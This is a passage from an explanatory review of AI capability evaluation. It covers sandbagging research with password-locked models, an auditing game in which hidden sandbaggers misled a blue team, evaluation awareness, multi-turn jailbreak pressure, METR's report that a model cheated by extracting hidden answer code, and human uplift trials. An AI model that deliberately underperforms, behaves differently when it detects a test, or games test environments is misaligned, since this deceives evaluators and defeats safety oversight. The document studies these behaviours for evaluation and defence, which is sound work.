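On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt did far better than fine-tuning. This does not necessarily contradict the 2024 result, because Niyigaba and colleagues used few demonstrations and multiple-choice benchmarks, the format on which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations.

The results of fine-tuning also varied widely between runs. When a prompt told Qwen3-32B to underperform, fine-tuning brought its accuracy on a set of science questions to an average of 77%, plus or minus 32 points, across five runs. An evaluator who fine-tunes once and sees no improvement has learned very little about the model's ability. It makes sense to repeat the fine-tuning, and also to try prompts, since the evaluator of a real model won't know how the ability is hidden.

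Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, looked for the mechanism behind sandbagging in three small models. They compared each model's activations in its honest and sandbagging states on 40 questions, then reset the main difference to its honest value at one layer. When the sandbagging came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, this restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, which needed a different intervention. Both interventions require having seen the model in its honest state, or at least knowing of a password that produces it, and an evaluator who suspects real sandbagging may have neither.

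### Trying to catch a sandbagger

Researchers who build a locked model already know it is hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether people who had not built the model could tell. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a trigger was present. The other three were harmless, but two behaved strangely by design, to arouse suspicion. A "blue team" then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect deception from a model's activations. In a second phase it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

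| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it imitate a weaker model on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless: overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless: sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
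| Yew | Harmless: a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers and sandbagged more broadly than the other. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a real weaker model. The probes indicated deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

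In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration of a task. Cedar's scores rose so much on several tests that the team changed its mind. The team ran out of time to do the same for the hacking challenges, so it missed Oak. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points.

However, the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain did not come from recovering the ability that the red team had hidden. Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always replied the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. A large gain after fine-tuning therefore suggests sandbagging but does not prove it.

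If one demonstration makes a model much better at hacking challenges in general, the evaluator should base the danger rating on the higher score, whether the model was sandbagging or just hadn't understood the task. If the model has only memorised one solution, as in tic-tac-toe, the higher score is misleading. Proof of sandbagging often matters less for rating danger than for deciding whether to trust the model's other results, or its developer.

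The fine-tuning also had to use the right task. Training Cedar on one test usually improved its results on others, but training Oak on other tests barely improved its hacking. Taylor and colleagues caution against reading their results as a detection rate, because the study had only ten models, counting a practice round, and one blue team, and both sandbaggers in the final game started from the same Llama model.

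### How realistic are artificial locks?

A password lock is a simple rule that someone trains into a model, usually with a short round of fine-tuning at the end of training. A real hidden ability might depend on context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues suspected that late fine-tuning would be easier to undo, so they compared it with locks that small models learned from the start of training. The locks learned from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations to remove, but still only a small number. The comparison used a toy task, so it's only modest evidence about large models.

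The researchers had also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which probably made the ability easier to bring back than one a model had picked up incidentally. The weak answers came from a model trained to imitate strong ones, so reinforcement learning had something to build on. Both differences suggest that elicitation will work less well on real cases.

Taylor and colleagues' red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models wrote no reasoning about it. A model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. It might also adapt to the evaluator's methods, which a password lock can't do.

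The difference between circuit-broken and password-locked models suggests that how the ability is suppressed matters a great deal, and nobody knows which artificial version, if any, resembles real underperformance. Even with better locks, researchers can check whether a technique recovers an ability only up to the level that the password reveals. If a model has abilities that nobody has seen, they have no known score to compare with.

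### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure it, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The paper reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and among models from the same company, the newest did best.

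These figures may be too low or too high. The models did better with some wordings of the question than with others, and one fixed set of questions understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so under-elicitation affects tests of evaluation awareness too. A model could also sandbag when asked whether it recognises a test, and Li and colleagues didn't check for this. The figures may instead be too high because asking the question can prompt a suspicion the model wouldn't otherwise have had.

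Models sometimes mention, without being asked, that they may be being evaluated. Li and colleagues cite findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. They also cite findings that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's system card (the report that a developer publishes with a model). Models that don't reason in writing made such remarks less than 1% of the time, but they didn't obviously behave as though they were unaware of being evaluated, so counting remarks gives only a minimum estimate of how often models are aware.

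A model that recognises a test won't necessarily score differently, just as a student who knows they are sitting an exam still tries hard. A model could hardly mistake WMDP's four-option questions for a conversation with a user, so for a static benchmark the useful question is whether recognition affects the answers. Recognition could lower the score, but it could also raise it, since a model may use its knowledge of how tests work to cheat.

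An evaluator can check whether signs of testing affect a model's score by changing those signs while keeping the task the same. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, adding a note about deployment to the sandbagging prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, bringing the score back to about 51%. Such cues can therefore matter a lot, though the experiment showed this only in a model that had been told to underperform. Altering internal features related to testing and deception recovered at most 25% of the lost accuracy. Altering a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so the 25% isn't good evidence that the researchers had found the mechanism.

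There is better evidence that evaluation awareness affects a model's safety behaviour than that it affects capability scores. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which suppressing a model's internal signs of this awareness changed how safely it behaved. These results are a reason to be cautious about low capability scores, but they don't show that ordinary models score lower on WMDP because they recognise the benchmark.

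### Two upper bounds

Evaluators use elicitation to set two different upper bounds on what could happen after release. The first is on what a person could get out of the model by working on it, and the second is on what the model might do when something in real use unlocks behaviour it didn't show in testing. Suppose a coding model never inserts a security flaw into a program during tests. A company may want to know whether a malicious user could make it insert one, and whether it might start doing so by itself once it recognises that the tests are over.

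The first bound only requires testers to do at least as well as the attackers, so fine-tuning supports it if the testers have at least as much skill, labour, data and access. The bound is temporary, because attackers can use techniques that people publish after the test. If a developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can repeat the test as methods improve and add safeguards if necessary, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

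For the second bound, outdoing human attackers isn't enough. The testers have to show that fine-tuning would have removed any underperformance, which requires three things:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it must also underperform on the training tasks. Oak violated this condition, because it behaved normally on everything except hacking. With ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing, a model that sandbags on only one has a 50% chance of never doing so in training.
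2. The training must penalise underperformance. This fails if the demonstrations are worse than what the model can do, as with those from Llama 7B, or if the graders can't tell a mediocre answer from the best one available.
3. The training must then actually remove the underperformance. Niyigaba and colleagues' results on password-locked models show that a few correct demonstrations may not be enough.

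The second condition gets harder to meet as models improve, because people can't easily demonstrate an ability that exceeds their own. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge results, but it can't reward strategies the model never tries, and a model could avoid trying its best ones. Testers can tell the model to use a particular strategy and check that it does, but they have to think of the strategy themselves.

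## Interactive tests and human trials

Even a model that isn't holding back can look weaker on a fixed question than it would in use, because it gets no feedback on whether its answer worked. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. When a program wouldn't run, usually because the model had got the exact name of a plate or a robot command wrong, a human assistant passed the error message back to the model, which consistently fixed the error in one try. The robot then assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments, which the researchers confirmed by sequencing. A test that marked only the first draft of each program would not have measured the model's ability to fix its errors.

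The model did worse when the researchers tested it on a computer alone, even though it could have checked its programs in a simulator. They suspect that it didn't always do so. Giving a model a tool is therefore not enough to show what it can do with the tool.

Recovery from errors matters most in long tasks. Suppose an attack on a network takes 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If one mistake ends the attempt, the model will complete 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). If it detects each failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, it will complete each step 99.75% of the time and the whole attack 92% of the time. In both cases, the model would score about 95% on written questions about the individual steps.

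In a conversation, a user can also supply a detail that the model needed or ask again about an instruction that made no sense. If the model refuses, the user can keep pressing it.

### Repeated questioning

Tests with several rounds of questions often measure whether a model keeps refusing, which concerns its safeguards more than its capability. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both in chemistry and biology for 12 commercial models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi), released over a span of 41 months.

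| Measure | Test | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3,773 four-option questions | Capability |
| Defence | 298 scenarios, each with five rounds of pressure from an automated adversary | Safeguards |
| Severity | 200 open-ended requests, scored only when the model complies | Mostly capability, once the safeguards have failed |

The knowledge score comes from a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored defence and severity from 0 to 100.

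Across the 12 models, the rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and defence, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between defence and severity. Jin and colleagues conclude that the three measures aren't redundant. That seems right, but 12 models are too few to say much more. The interval for knowledge and defence runs from 0.02 to 0.88, and none of the correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

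Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 each answered about 77% of the knowledge questions correctly, but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 on defence and DeepSeek-V3 only 60.2. Much of this gap may come from a filter on the provider's servers. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 68% of turns, apparently because the filter removed its replies, and the scoring counts an empty reply as a successful refusal. In the 76 scenarios where every turn got a reply, Claude Opus 4 scored 69.4. A provider can change such a filter without altering the model, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without it.

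The extra rounds revealed failures that a single question would have missed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused one hazardous request in the first round but had given detailed instructions by the fifth. This is evidence that its safeguards can weaken over a conversation, but not that the model has more knowledge than its other scores suggest.

Severity should be more informative about capability, but the scores ranged only from 69.3 to 78.0. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got only 44% of the chemistry questions right, scored 69.6, while GPT-5.5, which got 79.5% right, scored 72.8. It seems more likely that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, couldn't tell the difference than that a 2023 model produces material almost as dangerous as a 2026 model's. GPT-4o-mini also scored responses from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other judges did, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for the other families. That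 bias is nearly as large as the entire range of scores.

To check the judge, three experts independently scored 50 of the dialogues and 50 of the harmful responses:

- On defence, the judge's average was 82.5 and the experts' was 58.7, so the judge scored 23.8 points too high and made the models look safer than the experts thought they were.
- On severity, the judge's average was 60.4 and the experts' was 42.0, so it scored 18.4 points too high and made the output look more harmful.

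Subtracting a constant would not fix this, because the judge's defence scores were about 17 points too high for dialogues it labelled safe and about 40 too high for those it labelled unsafe. It ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts (rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for severity), and Jin and colleagues use it only to compare models. But if a company required a defence score of 80 for release, a model that experts would score at about 59 could pass.

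The knowledge test also has a weakness, since only 304 of its 3,773 questions deal specifically with hazards and the rest cover ordinary science. Scoring the models on those 304 alone left their order almost unchanged but lowered accuracy by up to 7.3 points. In a small pilot on hacking, three models all got more than 98% of the written questions right, so those questions couldn't distinguish between them, but their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

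### Agent tasks

A tester learns more about capability when a model has to produce something that works. Liu and colleagues gave eight models three such tasks in biology, ten times each. The models had programming tools and, in two of the tasks, web search. In the first task, the model designs short pieces of DNA that will assemble into a given sequence. In the second, it writes a program for a laboratory robot. The third tests whether a model could get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Software checks the submissions, so the scores don't depend on grading by a language model.

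For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists who could program and had a doctorate or equivalent experience, and gave them up to five hours per task. The experts averaged 33% on DNA design, 20% on the robot program and 22% on screening. Liu and colleagues report that all the models beat the median expert. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in all ten runs on DNA design, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the robot program. The models did worst on screening, for which nobody has published a method to copy.

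"Better than experts" is a generous description of these results. Some of the experts' mistakes were programming errors, which a biologist in a real laboratory could have asked a colleague to check. Each task also had only 9 to 13 expert submissions.

Refusals leave a larger gap in the evidence, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the screening task every time. The researchers correct their scores for refusals, but a model that always refuses has no answers to score, so the claim that every model beat the experts can't cover these three on this task. The refusals are encouraging evidence about the models' safeguards, but they don't show how capable the models are at the task, which nobody can determine without helpful-only versions.

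The robot experiments bring the evidence closer to real laboratory work, but there were only three attempts, all successful. A method that works half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight. The model also had the manufacturer's instructions for the DNA kit, and a person told it where the reagents were.

In cybersecurity, UK AISI has models attempt full attacks on its practice networks, or "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level hacking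 challenges, so those challenges alone would have given a tester a poor idea of how often it could carry out a whole attack.

McFadyen and colleagues, who reused data from this range, describe nine milestones that mark a model's progress through the 32 steps. Partial credit matters in a task this long because a pass-or-fail mark would have given Claude Opus 4.6 the same zero as a model that couldn't take the first step. The average can also mislead. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so its seven failures averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6 got.

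In May the institute reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview has an early version and a much stronger April version, and that some people had judged the model by the early version's benchmark results. Three and six successes don't prove much by themselves, because a gap at least that large would turn up about 37% of the time if both versions had the same chance of success.

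A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The version of Mythos Preview tested in April never finished it, but the newer version finished it in three of ten attempts. The institute had warned in April that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network. A model that fails early in a long task never attempts the later steps, so the failure can't rule out the ability to do them. Testers could start some attempts past the point where the model got stuck to find out what it can do there.

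Rule-out results can also go out of date quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend.

Even when a model completes a range, the result supports only a limited rule-in claim, because the ranges have no staff defending them and setting off alarms carries no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

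### Cheating

A model that can act on a computer may find a way to score well without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

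METR summarises its results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

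As with refusals, every way of scoring these attempts requires guessing what the model could have done. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could. Leaving the attempts out assumes those tasks were no harder or easier than the rest. The transcripts may not show which assumption is right, since the model stopped working on the real problem. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it lost all its data for several of the most informative long tasks.

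METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The rule makes sense for measuring useful work, because a customer who wants working software gains nothing from a faked test result. It is less cautious in a danger rating, where a low score can reassure people about a model that might have managed the task honestly. If the concern is hacking, the ability to find and exploit a bug in the test environment is also relevant.

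METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. Because the expensive interactive test had not settled the question, METR had to rely on less direct evidence, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

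A better remedy is to fix the bug and rerun the task. METR also believes that the prompts and exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help.

### Expert questioning

An expert who questions a model directly can follow up on a vague answer and recognise a confident mistake. This is slower than an automatic test, but it can uncover abilities that nobody thought to write a question about.

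In some tests, experts grade the model's answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* cites a Google evaluation in which specialists judged whether two Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. In red-teaming, experts actively try to get harmful material out of the model. According to the same paper, these exercises usually end as soon as the material appears, so they don't show whether a user could have acted on it. The reports also rarely include what the same person could have found with a search engine.

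Experts also differ from one another. The three who checked *FUSE* agreed closely on how to rank the dialogues, but on the 100-point defence scale two of them gave average scores of about 62 and the third gave an average of 51. If a developer had hired only the third expert, the models would have looked noticeably less safe.

Expert questioning is also a poor guide to what a novice could get from a model, because an expert knows the right terms, asks for missing steps and ignores bad suggestions. Researchers have to measure this by having novices use the model themselves.

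### Novices at a computer

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that a human uplift study compare people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. People in the first group should still have search engines and other ordinary tools. The paper defines uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it.

A value of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new ability. But one lucky success would also make the ratio infinite, so a reader also needs the numbers of people.

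Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made all three comparisons on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Their 57 participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with access to several models from 2025 were right a little over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. The authors' headline result is that assisted novices were 4.16 times as accurate (with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The assisted novices' accuracy was about three and a half times that of the internet-only group.

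On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, assisted novices scored 41.3%, unassisted novices 10.4% and experts 31.0%. Assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, including the Virology Capabilities Test. On the DNA design task in *ABC-Bench*, they scored 77.8% against 16.7%.

The best model alone often outscored novices who were using models. On a test of molecular biology, the best model got 49.2% and assisted novices got 25.3%, about half as much. A danger rating based on the model's score can therefore overstate what novices will get from it, but one based on the novices' scores can understate what they could get, since they would do much better if they learned to copy the model's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, though, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, so people sometimes contribute something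 themselves.

The size of the uplift also depends on what the control group has. In a long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and unassisted novices did slightly better than assisted ones (58.2% against 53.4%). The researchers think the paper had already supplied much of the help a model could have given. They also accidentally left out a required part of the prompt, and some models refused, so the result is hard to interpret.

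Of the participants with access to models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure indicates how easily novices could reach the models' abilities, but not how much those abilities helped them.

### Novices in a laboratory

All these tasks end with an answer on a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether help from language models carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups had the same four-hour introduction to language models and then 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

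The work was a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus common in laboratories. Participants also practised measuring small volumes of liquid, and they measured quantities of RNA. They got the goal of each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested capability more than safeguards.

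Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Two more completions in the group with models would have given that group the higher rate.

Other results slightly favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the assisted group succeeded about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the assisted participants than of the others reached the step.

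Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they hadn't planned to do before the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A novice with a 20% chance alone would therefore have about a 28% chance with a language model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. They estimated an 85.5% probability that the language models helped at all.

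Many of these models had outscored experts on written virology questions. Taken as a forecast of laboratory success, those scores implied a much bigger effect than the trial found. Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the assisted group and 12% of the other group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both groups' completion rates and the advantage of having a model.

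The transcripts suggest that one reason is that the models often gave participants wrong sequences or recommended the wrong reagents in the DNA task, although participants had little trouble getting instructions for cell culture. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The researchers had assumed that cell culture depended on tacit knowledge from a mentor, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. So the trial gives some support to both sides of the dispute about tacit knowledge.

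It would be wrong to conclude that written tests greatly exaggerate the danger, for three reasons.

The low completion rates made the trial much less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had designed it for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that a safety study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, such as a fivefold uplift. The pooled estimate makes a fivefold uplift on a typical task unlikely. The trial can't exclude a 2.6-fold uplift, and whether that would be acceptable is a separate question.

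The trial also used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended. Models have since improved at some of the work that held the participants back. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score when Liu and colleagues asked it to design DNA fragments for assembly, which is closely related to the task where the earlier models kept making mistakes. A repeat of the trial might turn out differently at that step, although someone would still have to do the work by hand.

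The participants weren't skilled at using the models. Forty percent of the assisted group never uploaded an image, even though they were struggling with equipment they could have photographed. An estimate of what an ordinary novice could do should include this under-elicitation by the user, but a determined attacker might practise for months. Heavier use alone doesn't seem to be enough, since participants who used the models more were not measurably more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. In other respects, the trial was easier than an attacker's work would be, because it provided an equipped laboratory and let participants do the tasks separately.

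In a smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to insert a gene into bacteria so that they would produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. This threefold difference is above the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval, but if ChatGPT had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The larger trial is much better evidence about the size of the effect.

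The Los Alamos study is more useful for what the researchers saw people do. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The model used in the study seemed to avoid this, but some of its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift studies should concentrate on such observations, because people and circumstances vary too much for formal tests of significance. That goes too far, because describing how a model helps doesn't show how often it does, although no developer can run a trial of 153 people for every release.

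Together, the two studies also show how hard it is to choose the task. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos recommend one that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any uplift will be visible. Hong and colleagues' core sequence met that condition, but it was nearly as hard for the people with models, so there was little to compare. Dividing the task into stages, which Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend, partly solves this problem. The intermediate steps were among the most informative results of the larger trial.

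*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests a way to run fewer human trials. Researchers would use earlier trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and run new trials mainly as spot checks. This would make written tests far more useful for rating danger, but it requires uplift results for many different models. Even the largest laboratory trial doesn't give separate results for individual models, because Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between them, as real users can.

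## Turning scores into ratings and risk estimates

Evaluators who can't wait for more human trials can instead turn scores into a rating by fitting a statistical model to the answers, labeling each question by the abilities it requires, or asking experts what the results imply about the chance of an attack. All of these methods start from answers collected with a particular prompt, set of tools and inference budget. If that testing was weak, the rating will be too low unless the method can correct for it.

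### Separating ability from difficulty

A percentage score depends on the questions as much as on the model, since 60% on easy chemistry questions is less impressive than 60% on hard ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, separates the two by placing the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item on a single scale. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the common two-parameter version:

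P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. On an item of difficulty 0, its chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. On items of difficulty 1 and 2, its chances are 50% and 18%. In practice, evaluators see only the answers and look for the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable.

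This lets evaluators compare models that answered different questions. If the discrimination is 1, a model that gets 60% on questions of difficulty −1 has an estimated ability of about −0.6, while one that gets 60% on questions of difficulty 1 has about 1.4. The method also gives little weight to uninformative questions. As ability rises from 0 to 2, the chance of success on a question of difficulty 1 goes from 12% to 88% if the discrimination is 2, but only from 45% to 55% if it is 0.2. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can add a third parameter that keeps the probability of success from falling below the chance of guessing correctly.

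An ability estimate also needs a margin of error, which depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on the items in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar items. Suppose a model always answers the same 60 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 40. Its accuracy on these items is exactly 60% every time the test is run. Its accuracy on similar items is less certain, with a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. A danger rating needs at least the wider interval, because attackers' tasks won't be the benchmark's own questions. But even that interval only covers similar items tested in the same way. If a bare prompt lowers the model's score by 20 points on these questions, it will probably lower the score by about as much on similar ones.

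### Many benchmarks at once

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to estimate abilities from a large collection of benchmark results. Social scientists have done this with latent factor models, which look for a few hidden abilities to explain why some scores rise and fall together. Kearns argues that the main ability such a model finds is often a proxy for the size of the AI model. Large AI models do better at most things, so a danger rating based on an estimate of "biological ability" might reflect only a model's size.

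Computer scientists have instead used scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, but Kearns objects that these ignore measurement error. His "structured capabilities model" combines scaling laws with latent factor models. It assumes that model size influences hidden abilities, which produce the scores with some error. On data from a public leaderboard, it fitted the scores better than latent factor models, by measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach. The prediction result bears on construct validity, because an ability estimate should predict more than the scores it came from.

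Kearns also expects that using many benchmarks will reduce the effect of faults in any one of them, by the law of large numbers. This works if the faults are independent. If ten benchmarks each have an independent error of about 6 points, the error in their average is about 1.9 points. But if the same bare prompt lowers every score by 20 points, the average is 20 points too low however many benchmarks use it.

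### A precise but wrong estimate

Under-elicitation can leave no sign that a statistical model could detect. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. With good prompts and tools, an AI model would have an ability of 1.5 and answer 82% of the items correctly. The evaluator instead uses a bare prompt, which has the same effect as lowering the AI model's ability by 2 on every item, to -0.5. It then answers about 38% correctly, or 151 items.

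The ability estimate is ln(0.3775 / 0.6225), or −0.5. Its standard error is 1 / √(400 × 0.3775 × 0.6225), or 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to −0.3. A competent user could obtain an ability of 1.5, which is more than 19 standard errors above the estimate. With 1,600 items, the interval would be half as wide and still centred on −0.5.

No analysis of these answers could reveal the mistake, because the formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. A capable model that loses 2 points of ability on every item gives the same pattern of answers as a model that is 2 points weaker.

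Uneven underperformance is easier to notice. Suppose half of the items have a difficulty of −2 and the other half 2, and the model refuses a random half of each. It will get about 49% of the easy items and 19% of the hard ones right. The best-fitting ability is −1.4, at which a model should get 64% of the easy items and only 3% of the hard ones. An evaluator who saw this mismatch would have reason to read the transcripts, but couldn't infer the model's real ability from it, because refusals are only one of several possible causes.

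An evaluator could add a term to the formula for the effect of a better prompt or scaffold. Estimating that term requires testing at least some models with and without the change, which is an elicitation experiment. The statistical model can then summarise the results and perhaps apply them to similar models, but it can't estimate the effect of a technique that nobody has tried.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a related formula to account for a model's tendencies, which can also make scores misleading. In their example, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500, even if both can do the arithmetic. The chance of success is therefore highest within a band of risk aversion and falls on either side. To represent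 this, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two curves of the kind above, one rising at the lower edge of the band and one falling at the upper edge.

They tested the idea on six families of language models, using prompts to push four tendencies in either direction: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and willingness to answer when unsure. Estimates of tendency and capability together predicted performance better than either alone. Most of these tendencies have little to do with danger, but willingness to answer clearly affects capability tests. The researchers measured tendencies with easy questions, so that lack of ability wouldn't explain the failures. An evaluator could measure reluctance the same way, but the easy questions would have to be about the sensitive subject, because a model that answers easy geography questions freely may still hold back on pathogens.

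### Scales of demand

A difficulty estimate doesn't show why an item is hard. A virology question may require an obscure fact, a long chain of reasoning or careful reading of a diagram, and a model that fails it might lack any of these. Demand scales are meant to distinguish these requirements.

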